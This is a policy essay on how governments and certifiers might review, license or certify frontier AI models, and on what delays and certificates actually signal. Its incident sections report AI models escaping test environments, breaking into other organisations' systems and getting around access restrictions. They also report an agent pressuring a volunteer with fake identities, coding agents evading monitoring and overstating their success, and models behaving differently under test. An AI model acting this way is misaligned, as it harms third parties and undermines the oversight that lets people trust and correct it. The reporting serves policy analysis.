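Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists other things the public does not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose access to American models before their release, which would end much of the most productive outside testing.

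### How officials could abuse the power

Critics fear that officials could use secret rules to help friendly companies, punish unfriendly ones and influence what models say. There is strong evidence that the rules are secret. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the exact cyber tests would let developers train models to pass them. Protect Democracy accepts this, and is asking for the procedure, the terms and the criteria for choosing partners, rather than the tests or the threshold. Without that information, a company couldn't tell whether officials had treated it like its competitors. The government says that the partner lists come from developers' confidential customer lists. That may justify hiding the names, but it doesn't explain why the criteria for choosing partners are secret.

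The secrecy already helps some companies more than others, whether or not anyone intends it to. A developer that has read the framework can plan its tests and launch dates around it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the document, and smaller labs told Fortune (2026) that they were unhappy. (Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking this sort of advantage through regulation, but here an administration he had advised created it.)

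Choosing the trusted partners gives officials another way to do favours. If a bank gets a model like Mythos a month before its rivals, it can repair its software first. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or that delays one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Nothing public suggests that either has happened, but because the partners' names are secret, voters might not find out if it had.

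There is more evidence for the fear that a government would use the power to punish companies. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 28 August a federal judge found the government's actions against the company "illegal and baseless", FedScoop reports in *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). But in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

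It is unknown whether that feud influenced the June export controls, and the administration's allies deny that it did. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 support their denial, because OpenAI also had to limit its model despite being on much better terms with the Pentagon. But OpenAI got a polite request and a preview, while Anthropic got a threat of prosecution and a complete shutdown. One innocent explanation for the difference is that Fable was already in public use and GPT-5.6 was not. A published standard would have protected the government as well as Anthropic, because officials could have pointed to the rule they were applying.

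The worry that officials would use the power to control what models say is the most speculative. Trump has issued an executive order against "woke AI", and Conner finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. China's registration system, which tests models for "core socialist values", shows that a power to block releases can be used to control a model's answers. No evidence has emerged of such a demand in the United States, but a developer that received one would have little reason to reveal it while waiting for clearance, especially if the change was small and the developer was losing customers because of the delay.

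### What a statute could cure

Anthropic, the Center for American Progress and the Brennan Center all want Congress to replace improvised controls with a law. On this view, the faults of 2026 come from the lack of a proper process and are no argument against letting the government block a dangerous model. The law would publish the grounds for blocking a release, require officials to give reasons and let developers appeal to a court. The Brennan Center suggests an independent authority to do the testing and perhaps the licensing. (Several of the bills described earlier would replace parts of the current system.)

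Such a law would probably have changed what happened in June. Lutnick could still have issued an emergency order on the Friday evening, but he would have had to name the danger and show Anthropic the evidence. Anthropic could then have told a judge within days that eight other models wrote the same demonstration attack. If the government had secret intelligence, the judge could have read it in private. The suspension might still have lasted 18 days, but the public would have had some reason to think it justified.

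The reply is weaker than it looks, because Commerce was already relying on a statute. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department privately tell a company it needs a licence where a product might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern. Congress wrote the Act broadly and exempted most decisions under it from the usual court review of federal agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

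Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either ground fits. The regulation concerns a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered citizens of every foreign country. It is also unclear whether using Fable counts as an export. A user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never the model's parameters. Under the department's own 2016 guidance, potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

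Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories copy American models by training their own on huge numbers of the models' answers. The essay counters that, in a close parallel, skilled engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

The department also used an unusually simple procedure. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked in a published congressional letter whether officials had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act. Kessler later testified that letters like the department's needed no interagency review. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the controls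 on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted them a week later, which gave the courts less reason to rule on whether the controls were lawful.

A new law would therefore have to limit existing powers as well as create a new one. Otherwise, an official who could not meet the new law's standard of evidence could send another export control letter instead. Conner proposes requiring disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, whatever authority the government uses.

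Court review would not stop every abuse. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and in the Pentagon case the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Officials can also harm a company without refusing approval, by repeatedly requesting more tests until a competitor has launched. A deadline for decisions would help limit such delays, as would a published record of how long each developer waited.

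The government has already blocked two models without a law from Congress giving it that power. If Congress does nothing, as someone who distrusts this administration might prefer, officials keep the tools that Kessler described, and developers get neither published criteria nor a reliable way to appeal.

### Whether a licence restrains speech in advance

A licensing law would also have to comply with the First Amendment. In free speech cases, American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, government orders that forbid speech before it happens. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint. If releasing a model is speech, a law that requires permission to release one would look like a prior restraint.

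There is a serious argument that blocking a model's release restricts speech. Developers decide what a model will discuss, how it will answer and which views it will treat as reasonable, much as an editor does. Users also have a right to receive information, and a refused licence would stop millions of conversations, nearly all of them harmless. Legion Legaltech argues in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects for the sake of free speech. According to PBS, the White House itself said in June that government oversight of all new models would chill free speech.

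The closest precedent involves the same export regulations that Lutnick used. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no adequate recourse to the courts. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding. But the panel's objections to the process apply almost word for word to the events of June 2026.

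On the other side, models can carry out actions as well as produce text. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did. Similarly, an agency that checks whether Ferret can break into a hospital's computers is testing what the model can do, not judging anyone's opinions. Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In a 2025 case involving Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do, at least at that early stage of the case.

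Whether a licensing rule would survive in court probably depends largely on what the agency tests. A rule based on whether a model writes working attack code would have a fair chance. A rule based on large-scale manipulation, which Google includes among its own thresholds, would be much more vulnerable, because officials would have to decide when persuasion becomes too effective. A rule about "woke" answers would almost certainly be struck down.

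The procedure also matters. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system, holding that the censor, not the cinema, must go to court and prove that the First Amendment didn't protect the film, and that any restraint before the court's decision must be brief. If judges applied this to AI models, licensing would lose its main advantage, which is that the developer has to prove the model safe. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to meeting the test, because the commerce secretary has to justify an order if the developer asks for a hearing. Anthropic's October bill, which requires a court order first, comes closer still. But the Supreme Court requires less of permits unrelated to content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it let a city require permits for large events in its parks because the rules were clear and applicants could go to court.

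The First Amendment can still apply to a system that is called voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors were formally free to ignore the lists, but the Supreme Court found that the threat of prosecution made this a system of informal censorship. A developer could make a similar argument about the request to limit GPT-5.6, though a court would first have to accept that releasing the model was speech. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next model is unlikely to bring that case.

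Publishing an open-weight model is closer to what Bernstein wanted to do than selling access to a hosted one, because the developer hands over the work itself. The comparison is imperfect because the judges in his case stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads billions of parameters that way, although researchers do study them. If courts accepted the comparison anyway, the government would have the least power to stop open-weight releases, which developers cannot undo.

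## Whether release is the right point to control

Controls at release, whether internal or external, cannot prevent harm that a model causes before release or after someone has changed it. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is an early statement of this objection. Thieves could steal a model that its developer had decided not to release, further training could remove a model's safeguards, and new tools could give it new abilities. CFG therefore wants governments to decide which systems are too risky before anyone builds them.

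### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

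A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, so no pre-release review would have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, copying some private test data into a public dataset. The government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, three days before the break-in began. But that clearance was for the public version, and OpenAI was running Sol internally with weaker safeguards.

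The evaluations ran without the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, which in later tests cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

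Anthropic had similar failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told it was in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had given it internet access. Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI admitted its role. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that one incident from April had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic did not find another incident, from January, until August.

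On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a further group of cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and said they had minimal impact. Fortune reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Haiku is a small model already on sale, so a rule covering only unreleased frontier models would not have applied to it.

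More testing before release would be a poor way to find such behaviour. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by scanning about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. At that rate, a reviewer would need about 141,000 similar runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. *Incident Report*, from the British institute AISI, describes 122 runs of a single challenge, in 10 of which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Watching every run is more promising than predicting from a sample which one will go wrong.

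An internal gate is the easiest of the three mechanisms to extend in this way. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at Sol's level or above uses tools in training or evaluation. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated system that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. These measures use computing power, slow research and make some tests less realistic.

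They also depend on the company understanding its own warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was.

A certifier could check for that kind of failure, but not by certifying the isolated environment alone. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment, but the models got out through flaws that nobody knew about, so such a certificate would probably have given false assurance. A certificate that required monitoring on every run and a named person with authority to stop a run would have been more useful. The certifier would need continuing access to confidential research, as METR now has at Anthropic.

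Licensing every internal experiment would be unworkable because a developer runs far too many. An agency could instead license the research facility, as the FAA approves an aircraft factory separately from the design. It could also require developers to notify it 30 days before they give tools to a new model above some level of ability, as the FDA does for drug trials. Either approach would delay research and give the agency access to valuable secrets. CFG's proposal goes further by having regulators decide before a model is developed, but at that stage nobody knows what the model can do. Regulators could judge little beyond its planned size and the precautions around it.

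Officials can also act without a licensing law. The October report prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Extending the gates to internal use matters more when release is slow. Developers often use a model internally before the public can. Anthropic, for example, was using Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data while only selected customers had access. If a licensing agency took ten months to approve a model, the developer might use it internally throughout. The agency's own tests would also add some danger. In the worst case from AISI's evaluations, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI now requires staff to justify internet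 access for each evaluation and is adding live monitoring. A licensing law should hold government testers to the same rules as developers.

### Open-weight models

Release is clearly the right point to control an open-weight model, because the developer cannot control it afterward. Yet the unpublished federal framework covers only closed models from American developers, three people familiar with the policy told Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

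Trump's AI framework exempts American open-weight models from review, probably for several reasons. Open models are less capable than the best closed ones. The framework also relies on cooperation before release, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that it explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models already released. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. However, Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American press reports, says that open models could face review later if their abilities jump.

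The case for reviewing open-weight models before release is stronger than these reasons suggest. Suppose a flaw in a model causes $1 million of damage a day. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the flaw after ten days, the damage totals $10 million. If the model is open-weight and people keep using copies for two years, the damage totals $730 million. Suppose also that delaying a safe model would lose $10 million. The developer should then hold back the hosted model if the probability of the flaw is above 50%. For the open-weight model, the threshold is about 1.4%.

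The capability gap between open and closed models is also less reassuring than it looks, because filters and account checks make it hard for a criminal to use a closed model's full abilities. An open model that is six months behind, with its refusals removed, may be the best tool the criminal can get. CFG cites research in which removing a model's safeguards cost as little as $200.

Staging can still help before a developer publishes a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). It published the weights on 4 November, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). During those 12 days, Moonshot could have corrected a fault that users found, or cancelled publication of the weights.

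Moonshot had also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This kind of safeguard comes with every copy of the weights, and it is harder to undo than a trained refusal because someone has to teach the model the missing material. But the previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up less than a fifth of the improvement, and 12 days is little time for outsiders to find out what the remaining improvement makes possible.

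A developer could extend its own staged release by hosting each model for three months before publishing the weights and stating in advance what would cancel publication, but it would lose users to rivals who published sooner. A certificate suits open weights in one respect, because the certifier can identify the exact file it tested, whereas a hosted model may change the next day. However, the certificate would not cover modified copies.

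A licensing agency could require developers to get approval before publishing a model, based on tests with the safeguards removed and after determined attempts to retrain it. To limit the burden on researchers and small firms, the agency could approve any model that adds little risk, as long as it tracked the total risk added by all such models. First Amendment objections would be strongest against this kind of licence, and developers abroad could still publish without one.

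### Models from other countries

No American agency can refuse Moonshot permission to publish a model in China. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the federal framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the leading open models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The framework relies on companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government.

A country can still control who offers a foreign model as a service within its borders. China's registration rules apply to services for the public in China wherever the model comes from. A US licence could require American cloud companies to get approval before offering a powerful foreign model. In 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It has also weighed putting Chinese developers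 on the Entity List, which would largely cut them off from American technology.

These controls would not affect a criminal who had already downloaded the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints.

Restrictions could also hurt defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines to respond to the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A ban on such models would have deprived Hugging Face of that tool. But a licence that bound only American developers would give Chinese developers the advantage that Sacks fears.

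The US government has no authority over Moonshot's internal gate, although the company's decision to remove cyberattack material suggests that foreign developers have their own reasons to be careful. Certificates can work across borders more easily than licences. A bank in the United States or Japan could require one from any supplier, and a Chinese developer might accept a certifier in a third country even though it would never send an unreleased model to CAISI. Aviation authorities already accept much of one another's work under bilateral agreements, but each can still disagree, as China and the European Union did when they grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. A similar arrangement for AI would need shared tests, and governments will hesitate to share tests that show how to attack their own systems.

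### Changes after approval

An approved model may not stay the same for long. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 changed a product that millions of people were already using. Developers can treat an update like that as a new release and repeat the relevant tests, though this makes repairs slower. Changes that the developer does not make are harder to deal with. Suppose a security firm buys access to Ferret and gives it passwords to its clients' networks. The model's parameters are the same as on the day of approval, but it can now do things that no reviewer tested.

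The software around a model can matter as much as the model, and a business that builds its own agent may use neither ChatGPT's instructions nor its surrounding software. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the description was correct. A reviewer could therefore refuse a model that would behave acceptably in real use, or approve one that would not.

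Problems also arise in real use. In 8,600 coding sessions, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion of monitoring and severe overstatement of success, each in about 2% of sessions.

The business that uses the model is often best placed to catch these. It can limit which files an agent may open, keep records, and require a person to approve any payment above a certain sum. Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that developers and regulators should control dangerous capabilities, but that the business should have the final say over each important action because it knows the context and bears the consequences. Wang's company promotes a method for doing this. The EU's AI Act already gives businesses that use high-risk systems duties including human oversight, monitoring and keeping logs.

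This argument is persuasive where the business bears the consequences. A bank whose agent pays the wrong supplier loses its own money. But if the agent breaks into another company's servers, most of the loss falls on someone who never agreed to the bank's rules, so the bank has the same incentive as a developer to take too much risk. Small firms may also have no one who can judge what an agent should be allowed to do.

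A certificate that lapses automatically, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings, could cover changes customers make after release if it named the tools and permissions they may give the model. Someone would have to check compliance, and customers would have to let the certifier see how they use the model. Aviation is stricter, requiring a company that makes a major change to someone else's aircraft design to get a supplemental type certificate for the change.

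That rule would overwhelm any agency if it applied to every business that connects a model to a new tool. If 100,000 businesses did so in a year and only 1% of the changes needed review, the agency would have 1,000 cases. At $750,000 each, the amount CAISI could now spend on each frontier release, the reviews would cost $750 million, or 50 times CAISI's present funding. Even at a tenth of that amount per case, they would cost five times its funding. A licence could more realistically set standard limits for ordinary customers and require separate approval only for a few uses, such as giving an agent like Ferret control of a power grid or a hospital network.

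## What a withheld model or a certificate tells the public

A hospital that buys an AI agent can try it on its own paperwork, but it cannot check whether the same model would help somebody attack another hospital. Most customers can check even less, so they have to rely on signals such as a developer's decision to hold a model back, a certificate on its website or a government's permission to sell. They learn less from a signal that a careless company could also have sent.

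### When a delay is informative

Michael Spence developed the theory of signaling in the 1970s, using education as his example. Employers can see a job applicant's degree but not how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's model, productive people find studying easier, so they get degrees and others don't, even if the degree teaches nothing useful. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains the Nobel prize that Spence shared, stresses that signaling works only if the signal is sufficiently harder or more expensive for some senders to produce than for others.

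Suppose a reputation for being careful is worth $50 million to an AI developer, and delaying a release by eight weeks costs a careful company $20 million and a careless one $80 million. The careful company gains a net $30 million by delaying. The careless one would lose $30 million, so it releases at once. Anyone who sees a delay can therefore infer that the company is careful. The inference holds because the value of the reputation lies between the two costs.

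In reality the costs might differ less, since both companies lose sales while they wait. But a careful company counts the harm it avoids as a gain, and it can use the time for repairs it wanted to make anyway. The length of the delay matters too. If the costs build up evenly, the careless company loses 10 a week and would wait up to five weeks for a reputation worth 50, so a shorter delay doesn't show that a company is careful. The careful company loses 2.5 a week and could wait up to 20 weeks.

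Publicity can make a delayed release uninformative. If limited access brings each company attention worth 80, that attention fully offsets the careless company's loss from delaying. Both companies then delay, and the public learns nothing about either from the delay.

Less publicity only weakens the signal. Suppose half of all developers are careful, the publicity is worth 40, and a reputation's value rises in proportion to the public's confidence. A careless company then has to recover only 40 from its reputation, which it can do as long as the public is at least 80% confident that a company that delays is careful. Confidence falls to that level when one careless company in four delays.

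Spence's theory also allows for the opposite failure, in which employers think a degree means nothing, so applicants have no reason to get one. Similarly, if the public dismisses every delay as a stunt, a careful developer gets no credit for waiting. False accusations of hype, like false alarms, can therefore do lasting damage.

### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

OpenAI faced such accusations within days of withholding GPT-2 in February 2019. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from academic language researchers, who complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to attract media attention. These are separate complaints, since OpenAI could have withheld an unremarkable model out of caution or a powerful one for publicity.

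François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision fearmongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat*. The machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the supposed danger as clickbait, according to a commentary on Zeus News.

When OpenAI announced the model, Jack Clark, then its policy director, called the decision to withhold it an experiment and said the company was not sure it was right. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, Clark did not expect the decision to save the world from bad actors, but thought somebody had to start the conversation. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* describes the debate that followed as the most attention-grabbing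 of 2019 on AI governance.

OpenAI's partners showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2, but nobody found strong evidence of misuse. Propagandists did later use language models, as OpenAI had predicted, but with less effect than the headlines of 2019 suggested. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its much stronger later models, and that none seemed to have gained a significantly larger audience by using them.

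The delay was weak evidence that OpenAI was being careful. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2, so waiting cost it little revenue, and a careless laboratory could have done the same. Attention was also valuable to OpenAI, which set up a for-profit company that March and received $1 billion from Microsoft in July, though nothing shows that GPT-2's fame helped. Its later conduct is better evidence of care, because a company that wanted only the February headlines would not have needed to spend nine months giving models to outside researchers and publishing what they found.

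### Mythos Preview and the same charge

Seven years later, Anthropic faced the same accusation over Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus considers the two episodes the same routine, and points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that three people listed as authors on the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark, now work at Anthropic.

Other critics separated the model from the motive. David Sacks said the world had to take the threat from Mythos seriously, but that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics", according to The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026). Alex Stamos, of the security start-up Corridor, also accepted the threat but mocked the company's "marketing schtick", which he compared to announcing the atomic bomb in a cute cartoon. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concedes that Anthropic's caution may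 be justified but finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in it. (Several of the loudest warnings came from security companies, which sell more when people are worried.)

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus also questioned the model's power. He argued that Anthropic had tested it with some protections switched off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

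Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could check some of this because it had access to the model. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

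The institute's results support one of Marcus's objections. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize Mythos for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute could therefore conclude only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary computers before reaching the equipment.

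Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a month later a newer version finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the corporate attack could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for solving Cooling Tower for the first time.

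In February, AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend. Anthropic's claim that its model was powerful therefore holds up well, and better than OpenAI's claim about GPT-2 did. But within about a month it was clear that Anthropic was not the only company that could build such a model.

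### Powerful or careful

None of these tests measured how careful Anthropic was. The publicity may well have covered the cost of holding Mythos back. The Star reports that the heads of America's biggest banks met the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the treasury secretary that week to discuss the model's security implications. Few advertising campaigns get a product discussed at that level, and many of those banks were potential customers. By Spence's reasoning, a careless company with an equally impressive model might also have held it back.

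Critics felt vindicated when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was the first widely available model in the Mythos class and came two months after the company had judged its predecessor too dangerous to release. Marcus complained that Anthropic had simply "tacked some guardrails on". Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asks why, if Mythos was so dangerous, the company released Fable at all and then fought a government that was doing what Anthropic claimed to want. The article presents Anthropic's actions as understandable and its way of justifying them as what sets the company apart.

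Marcus underrates the guardrails, which had held up well in outside testing before the launch. The two months also gave partners time to repair some of the flaws Mythos had found. Anthropic's work during that time is better evidence of care than the delay itself, though outsiders know about much of it only from Anthropic.

Amodei has addressed a related complaint, that his warnings have turned the public against AI. In a passage Willison (2026) quoted in August, he calls the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades, and doubts that a glitzy, positive marketing campaign would help. That leaves open whether the warnings are themselves marketing. But if they did turn the public against AI, they would be poor advertising to consumers, though they might still impress investors and corporate buyers.

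A developer can separate the two messages by withholding a model for an unflattering reason. OpenAI did so when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for being deceptive and exceeding its instructions, faults that would not attract customers. The company could still hope for some credit for honesty, but a careless competitor would have had much less reason to copy this decision than to copy the launch of Mythos.

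### What a pass is worth

Certificates have the same problem, because unsafe products can get them too. Suppose half of all products are safe, and an evaluator passes 95% of safe products and 30% of unsafe ones. Of 1,000 products, 475 safe and 150 unsafe products pass. A customer who sees a pass should therefore raise their estimate of the probability that the product is safe from 50% to 76% (475/625).

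A failure would be more informative. Only 25 safe products fail, compared with 350 unsafe ones, so a product that fails has a 93% chance of being unsafe. But the company usually decides which results to show. If it can try several evaluators in secret and publish only a pass, an unsafe product has several chances to be lucky:

| Evaluators the company may try | Safe products that get a pass | Unsafe products that get a pass | Probability that a product with a pass is safe |
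|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 76% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 51% | 66% |
| 3 | Nearly 100% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 83% | 55% |

The figures assume that the evaluators make independent mistakes. If they all used the same test, a second attempt would help an unsafe product less. Making companies disclose every application would restore the 76%, because customers could then see the failures.

A simple measure of a certificate's strength is the pass rate for safe products divided by the pass rate for unsafe ones. This ratio is about 3.2 (95/30) with one evaluator and falls to 1.5 with three secret attempts. At a ratio of 1 the certificate gives no information about safety, and below 1 a customer should trust a certified product less than an uncertified one.

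That last case can happen when certification is voluntary. A developer with a good reputation may not need a certificate, while one that customers distrust has a strong reason to seek one. If every unsafe developer in the example applied but only 30% of safe ones did, 300 of every 1,000 unsafe products would get a certificate and only 285 of every 1,000 safe ones. Certified products would then be slightly less safe than the rest, even though the evaluator was just as good as before.

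### The TRUSTe seal

This happened to TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices and let them display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's member list with automated safety tests of about half a million popular websites by the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor signed up for emails and counted the junk that followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. It rated 5.4% of TRUSTe's 924 certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. By the measure above, the seal's strength was about 0.45.

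Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring any member to change anything. Its membership also became less trustworthy. By SiteAdvisor's later ratings, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. The early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less scrupulous companies could then benefit from.

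BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor, did better. It checked applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own conditions. Only three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, which gives a strength of about 2.4, although three sites are too few for a precise estimate. This strictness led to a backlog, and BBBOnLine eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

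TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures show that the company did some checking, but not that it turned away the right applicants. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules barely covered. (Edelman disclosed that he also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) But visitors who saw the word "trust" on a seal probably didn't know which kinds of misconduct it covered, so even an accurate certificate could have misled them.

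Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive if some users are slow to learn to ignore it or never do, although in theory people should learn and the seal should disappear. Websites can test whether a seal increases sign-ups by showing it to a random half of visitors, without knowing whether the seal is deserved.

### Whether AI labels change trust

Experiments with AI labels have produced mixed results. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and found that a label increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were higher. A later study by Wischnewski and colleagues found no increase in trust, according to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025).

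One possible explanation is a tipping point, where a label can reassure people who are unsure about a system but does little when they already trust it. *Bridging the Communication Gap* adds that labels may also do little for very untrustworthy systems. If so, labels would most easily sway the public about the systems it knows least about, which include most frontier models.

People may also say they value certification but not respond to a certificate when they see one. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on software that manages investments, cites a survey in which about 71% of people who had used such software called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. It also cites experiments in which labels had no effect on trust, perhaps because participants did not know what the labels meant.

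The wording can change what people believe about a product. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word did not significantly affect how they judged three specific situations, but those who read "trustworthy" thought the technology easier to use and more benevolent. A car's software has no goodwill towards its passengers, so no test of the product could justify the impression of benevolence.

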